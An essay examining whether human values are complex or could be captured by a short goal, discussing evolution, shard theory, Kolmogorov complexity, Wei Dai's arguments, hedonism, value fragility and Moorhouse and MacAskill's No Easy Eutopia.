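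Yudkowsky's explanation depends on the order in which abilities evolved. Animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could plan far ahead. An ape can't foresee that eating fruit in autumn will help it survive the winter and mate in spring, but if the fruit tastes good, the ape will learn where to find more. Selection therefore favoured separate rewards for many things that tended to lead to reproduction, such as food, sex, nests, alliances and helping siblings. When our ancestors became able to plan, they needed only a small change to start planning how to get these things. Replacing all the rewards with a single goal would have meant redesigning the brain, and selection can't do that in one step. So people want sugar, children, status and music whether or not these still help them reproduce.

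This is a good reply to anyone who says that people really want to spread their genes, because it separates the cause of a desire from its object. It is weaker against a hedonist, who can say that our ancestors planned how to get rewards, that those rewards were pleasures, and that people have pursued pleasure ever since. The evidence against the hedonist's claim comes from people who turn pleasure down, not from evolution.

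Yudkowsky's account also leaves open how long a description of human values would be, since each separate reward might be easy to define.

### What people are born with and what they learn

Some researchers think the inborn part is fairly small and people learn the rest. In 2022 Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, proposed that most of the human brain, including the cortex, starts with almost no useful content and has to learn it. A much smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn reflexes and the circuits that produce rewards. For example, babies blink from birth, but they aren't born wanting money or fearing death in the abstract.

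Alex Turner and Quintin Pope's shard theory, from the same year, describes how rewards could produce values. When a small child tastes juice, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to drinking it, such as the thought of reaching for the carton. After enough repetitions in different places, the child has a general tendency to steer towards juice when it seems to be available. Turner and Pope call such a tendency a shard. Other rewards build shards concerned with parents, friends and games.

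On this theory, the child comes to want juice and friends, not reward itself. An adult who cares about his family may therefore refuse a very rewarding drug that would make him indifferent to them. If the theory is correct, it fills the gap that Yudkowsky's account left for the hedonist. Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* defends a related view, that values are mental representations encoding the brain's value function. In reinforcement learning, a value function is a learned estimate of how much reward a situation will lead to, so on this view values depend on experience as well as inborn rewards.

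The size of the genome limits how much can be inborn. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. At two bits each, they fit into about 775 megabytes. An adult brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. Recording a single bit about each connection would take some 16,000 times as much space as the genome, so genes can't specify each connection and can only supply rules for growing and learning.

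The inborn part of human values must be much smaller than the genome's 775 megabytes, because the genome also has to specify the rest of the body. Chris Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that natural selection preserves only about 8 per cent of the genome, which is about 64 megabytes. But that is enough for more than 20,000 pages of code, and Arbital claims only that human values won't fit on one page. The size of the genome therefore rules out an enormous inborn list of values, but it doesn't show that the inborn part is short.

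### Experience has to be described too

Suppose the inborn rewards and the learning rule do turn out to be short. The Kolmogorov complexity of a person's values, written K, then has this upper limit:

K(values) ≤ K(rewards and learning rule) + K(experience) + c

Here c is the length of a small program that applies the learning rule to the experience. If the rewards and the rule take up one megabyte, someone who has that megabyte still can't work out what a particular woman values. They also need to know what shaped her, such as the grandmother she admired and the religion she left. The same rule would have given her different values if she had grown up in medieval Japan.

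But the formula gives only an upper limit, and most of what happens to people doesn't affect their values. People with very different childhoods usually end up caring about their friends and children. If almost any childhood produces these values, a program needs to include only one typical childhood instead of everyone's. That would make the program much shorter, but even a typical childhood includes adults who comfort, praise and punish the child according to their own values. The program would have to describe those adults too, or how their values arose.

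It therefore matters whether a short rule can generate the experience. A chess program that learns by playing against itself gets all its experience from the rules of chess, so a short program can generate everything it learns, even if the result fills a large file. The laws of physics might generate human experience in the same way. But a program that used them would be like the one that replays evolution, which Arbital excludes because nobody could run it.

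Values might also follow from one another. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that human values have a "generative rational structure", which would let an observer infer some of a person's values from others and not only from behaviour. For instance, if you know that a man wants his friends to be honest with him, you can guess how he would feel about a friend who flattered him. This challenges the claim that value consists of many independent facts. However, a rule that derives some values from others still needs values to start from and beliefs that connect them. De Font-Reaulx's argument gives a reason to expect a description shorter than a plain list, but not necessarily a short one.

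### Complex values with a simple future

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, accepts that people's present values are complex but doubts that this matters as much as other writers think. His 2010 post *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* describes an alien who has every human value plus a desire, stronger than any of them, to fill the universe with "orgasmium", an imaginary material that does nothing but feel pleasure. While he can't do this, he lives much like anyone else. But if he gave his values to a superintelligent machine, the universe would become very simple, even though his values are at least as complex as ours.

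Wei Dai adds that simple values can lead to complex outcomes. A company whose only goal is profit may produce thousands of different goods. So the complexity of what someone builds doesn't show how complex their values are.

He suspects that people may be somewhat like the alien, because most human values don't grow much with extra resources. Suppose friendship and novelty can each add at most 100 units of value to the future, while each happy life adds one. With enough resources for a million happy lives, the total is 1,000,200 units. A machine that ignored friendship and novelty would lose only 200 of them, or 0.02 per cent. Someone with complex values could then get nearly everything they wanted from a machine with a short goal.

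Wei Dai pointed out that the argument assumes human values can be added together, and he wasn't sure they can be. If a happy life is worth having only when it contains some friendship and novelty, a million happy lives without them are worthless.

### Would reflection make values simpler?

In *What's wrong with simplicity of value* (2011), Wei Dai argued that even the complexity of our own values is in doubt. If a person's real values are the ones they would endorse in reflective equilibrium, much of what people now pursue might be mere behaviour that they would abandon after enough thought. In that case, the evolutionary argument explains why people have so many drives but doesn't show that their real values are complex.

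He used boredom as an example. He gets bored, but sometimes wishes he got bored less easily. When he asked why he wouldn't want a future in which people happily repeated the same experience, he could find little except a wish to look like someone who enjoys a challenge, and he didn't want to base his values on that. He also thought people need a reason to turn a tendency into a value, but don't need one to discard it.

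A year later, Muehlhauser and Helm similarly suggested that reflection might simplify people's values. They asked whether someone who could choose their own preferences, instead of accepting the ones evolution and culture gave them, would still demand regular ice cream.

One of several objections readers raised to Wei Dai's post was that many values are self-reinforcing. A father who reflects on whether to go on loving his children will decide using his present values, which include that love. Another reader replied that beliefs are self-reinforcing too, and that this is no reason to keep them. But facts can show that a belief is false, and it isn't clear what could show that a father's love is mistaken. The reply is strongest for someone who thinks there are moral facts for values to match.

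Another objection was that the result of reflection depends on where a person starts. Someone who distrusts simplification could protect their values against it before reflecting further, while Wei Dai might end up with far fewer values. He agreed that people might end up with different values, and concluded only that someone who expects their own values to be simple could be right. The complexity thesis would then be true of some people and false of others.

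Reflection might also change how people rank their values without removing any. One reader approved more of writing a novel than of reading funny websites, but still wanted to read the websites once the writing was done. Reflection could even lengthen the description of someone's values. A man who decides that animal suffering matters then has to decide which animals can suffer and how their pain compares with his own.

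Nobody has reached reflective equilibrium, so the evidence about where it would lead is indirect. Some comes from philosophers, who have spent longer than most people thinking about what is good. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about half of them favoured the view that several different things make a life go well, and about one in eight favoured hedonism. This is some reason to doubt that reflection leads most people to a single value, though philosophers may just have started with different intuitions from other people.

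### The case for pleasure alone

The best-known candidate for a short replacement is value hedonism. Bentham and Mill combined it with a duty to maximise happiness for all sentient beings everywhere, as a guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking explained. Modern hedonists have to explain why so many people think other things are good too. A common argument goes roughly like this:

1. Evolution and culture would have given us most of our intuitions about what is good whether or not they were true.
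2. So these intuitions are poor evidence that knowledge, loyalty or anything else is good in itself.
3. We know that pleasure is good in a different way, by feeling it.
4. So pleasure is the only thing we have good reason to think is good in itself.

The philosopher Neil Sinhababu bases his version mainly on disagreement. He argues that people disagree so much about morality that most ways of forming moral beliefs must be unreliable. He makes an exception for introspection, and compares noticing that pleasure is good to noticing that lemon yellow is bright. De Lazari-Radek and Singer rely more on evolution. They argued in 2012 that natural selection explains why people favour themselves and their relatives, but can't explain why some people conclude that a stranger's good matters just as much as their own. They think people reach that conclusion by reasoning, and that an evolutionary explanation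 therefore doesn't undermine it.

An argument that explains away beliefs in this way is called a debunking argument, and this one seems to apply to beliefs about pleasure and pain too. An animal that didn't mind being burned would soon die. Evolution would therefore have made us think that pain is bad whether or not it is. Guy Kahane put this to de Lazari-Radek and Singer in 2014 as a dilemma. Either an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit a belief, in which case they must give up the belief that suffering is bad, or it isn't, and their argument against favouring one's family fails.

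A hedonist can reply that we don't infer that pain is bad from an inherited belief, because its badness is part of how it feels. This is the most plausible part of the case for hedonism, but Sharon Street had already argued in 2006 that evolution also explains our tendency to experience pain as something to avoid. I can know by introspection that a feeling is pleasant and that I would like it to continue. It is much less clear that I can know by introspection that everyone has a reason to produce more such feelings, which is the claim the utilitarian needs to establish.

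Disagreement is a problem for Sinhababu too, because people disagree about pleasure. Many think a torturer's enjoyment of his work is not good at all, while a hedonist must say it is good in itself and bad only because of the pain that goes with it. Sinhababu could dismiss the opposing intuition as unreliable, but then introspection has not settled the matter for the people who have it.

The step from "pleasure is good" to "only pleasure is good" also works only if the debunking argument removes all the evidence that anything else is good. Someone who learns that evolution may have shaped their belief that knowledge is valuable should become less confident in that belief, but this gives them no reason to be confident that knowledge is worthless.

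Value hedonism is a claim about what is good, so it could be true even if what people value is complex. But it wouldn't immediately give a programmer a short goal. Wei Dai's readers pointed out that utilitarians have no formal test for finding pleasure and pain in the world, and no agreed way to compare infinitely large worlds. Wei Dai answered that utilitarians had hardly tried to state their theory so precisely until recently. A finished version might be much longer than a slogan but much shorter than a description of everything people now care about.

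### What would it cost to leave a value out?

If people adopted a short goal, how much they lost would depend on how their values combine. Yudkowsky thinks that losing a single value could ruin the future, as in his example of a mind that lacks boredom and replays one excellent experience forever. He doesn't say this about every value. He names sympathy, boredom and consciousness in *In Praise of Boredom* as the three whose loss would do the most damage, and suggests that we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just these.

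Suppose someone has ten equally important values and scores a future from 0 to 1 on each. They could judge the future as a whole by averaging the scores or by multiplying them:

| Scores | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Nine values at 1, one at 0 | 90% | 0% |
| Nine values at 1, one at 0.5 | 95% | 50% |
| All ten values at 0.9 | 90% | 35% |

If values add, a future missing one that would contribute a tenth of the total still has 90 per cent of its possible worth, but if they multiply, it has none. When values multiply, small shortfalls in every value also compound into a large loss.

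Neither adding nor multiplying fits all human values. Consciousness seems to act as a multiplier, since most people would see little point in a beautiful city with nobody there to experience it. Music seems to add, because a world without music would be worse than ours but would keep most of what makes ours worth living in. A mixed rule might multiply the scores for the three values Yudkowsky names by the average of the other seven. Losing one of the seven would then lower the total by 14 per cent, while losing one of the three would reduce it to zero. So the danger of a short list depends on which values it leaves out, and a long list that omitted consciousness could be just as dangerous.

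The harm also depends on how hard someone pursues the goal. In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, Carlsmith (2024) defines fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. A neighbour who never gets bored is harmless, but the mind in Yudkowsky's example is alarming because it controls the whole future and looks for the single best way to use it.

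Some critics think that any intelligent agent would need something like boredom, because an agent that never tried anything new would miss better options. This reason applies only while the agent is still searching. Once it is confident it has found the best experience, it has no reason to keep looking unless it values variety for its own sake.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, offered a different objection in 2022. People's values already differ in many small ways, yet we don't usually think that a future shaped by someone else's values would be worthless. She also noted that machines have learned from examples to produce realistic human faces, without omitting features such as the nose, although nobody could write out a full description of a face. Defenders of fragility can reply that these machines are built to produce typical faces. A machine that searched for the most face-like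 image possible might produce something very strange, and Yudkowsky is worried about that kind of search.

### *No Easy Eutopia*

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) gives a newer form of the argument, applied to how good the future will be if humanity survives. It calls a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best one that humanity could realistically achieve. Its main claim is that very few futures are mostly great, and that even many that look wonderful fall short of this standard.

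They illustrate this with a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to live as they like, with no war and very little animal suffering. It could still contain a serious moral mistake, such as owning conscious computer programs as property or being wrong about what makes a life go well. If hedonism is true, people who fill their world with friendship and achievement might be wasting resources that could have supported far more bliss. But a world of blissful machines might lack almost everything that matters if hedonism is false.

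Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that such factors may multiply. In their simple model, a future has several independent scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and its value is their product. Their figures match a model with five scores. The average future is worth about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others is worth 0.034, and one better than 99.9 per cent of them is worth about 0.48.

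If 0.48 counts as the best realistic future, only about 1.5 per cent of futures in this model are mostly great. If you average the five scores instead of multiplying them, the figure is about 69 per cent. The result also depends on the scores being independent. If a wise society tends to get everything right and a foolish one everything wrong, so that all five scores are always equal, about 13 per cent of futures are mostly great even when the scores are multiplied. The model shows what follows if the factors multiply, but it doesn't provide evidence that they do.

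Moorhouse and MacAskill have a second argument that doesn't depend on this model. Many moral views imply that twice as many good lives are twice as good. About 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's reach, so on these views an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. To get a mostly great future, people would have to use nearly all the resources in those galaxies in almost the best way.

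Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most reasonable views are "fussy" about what counts as a mostly great future. A view could avoid this if it held that value has an upper limit and that a common-sense utopia already comes close to it, but they argue that this is true only of a narrow range of views. If good and bad things have separate limits, then in a civilisation spread across the universe, even a tiny proportion of bad things could add up to enough to cancel most of the good. If you subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, small amounts of bad no longer matter so much. But this has an implication they find implausible, which is that a universe with a million galaxies of happiness and a million of equally weighty misery is no better than extinction, while adding one happy solar system makes it nearly as good as possible.

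That is a real problem for the formula, but someone can be more confident that the common-sense utopia is close to the best than that any particular formula is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill define value by the gambles a moral view recommends, and they acknowledge that their claim implies we should prefer a 60 per cent chance of a near-perfect future, with a 40 per cent chance of extinction, to the certainty of many futures that seem wonderful. Most people would probably refuse that gamble, either because their values are less fussy than Moorhouse and MacAskill think reasonable or because they fail to appreciate how much larger and better the future could be. Moorhouse and MacAskill favour the second explanation, but in assessing a thesis about what people value, we should count the refusal as some evidence for the first.

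Their argument also doesn't support the claim that values require a long description. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, is one of the shortest moral theories and also one of the fussiest.
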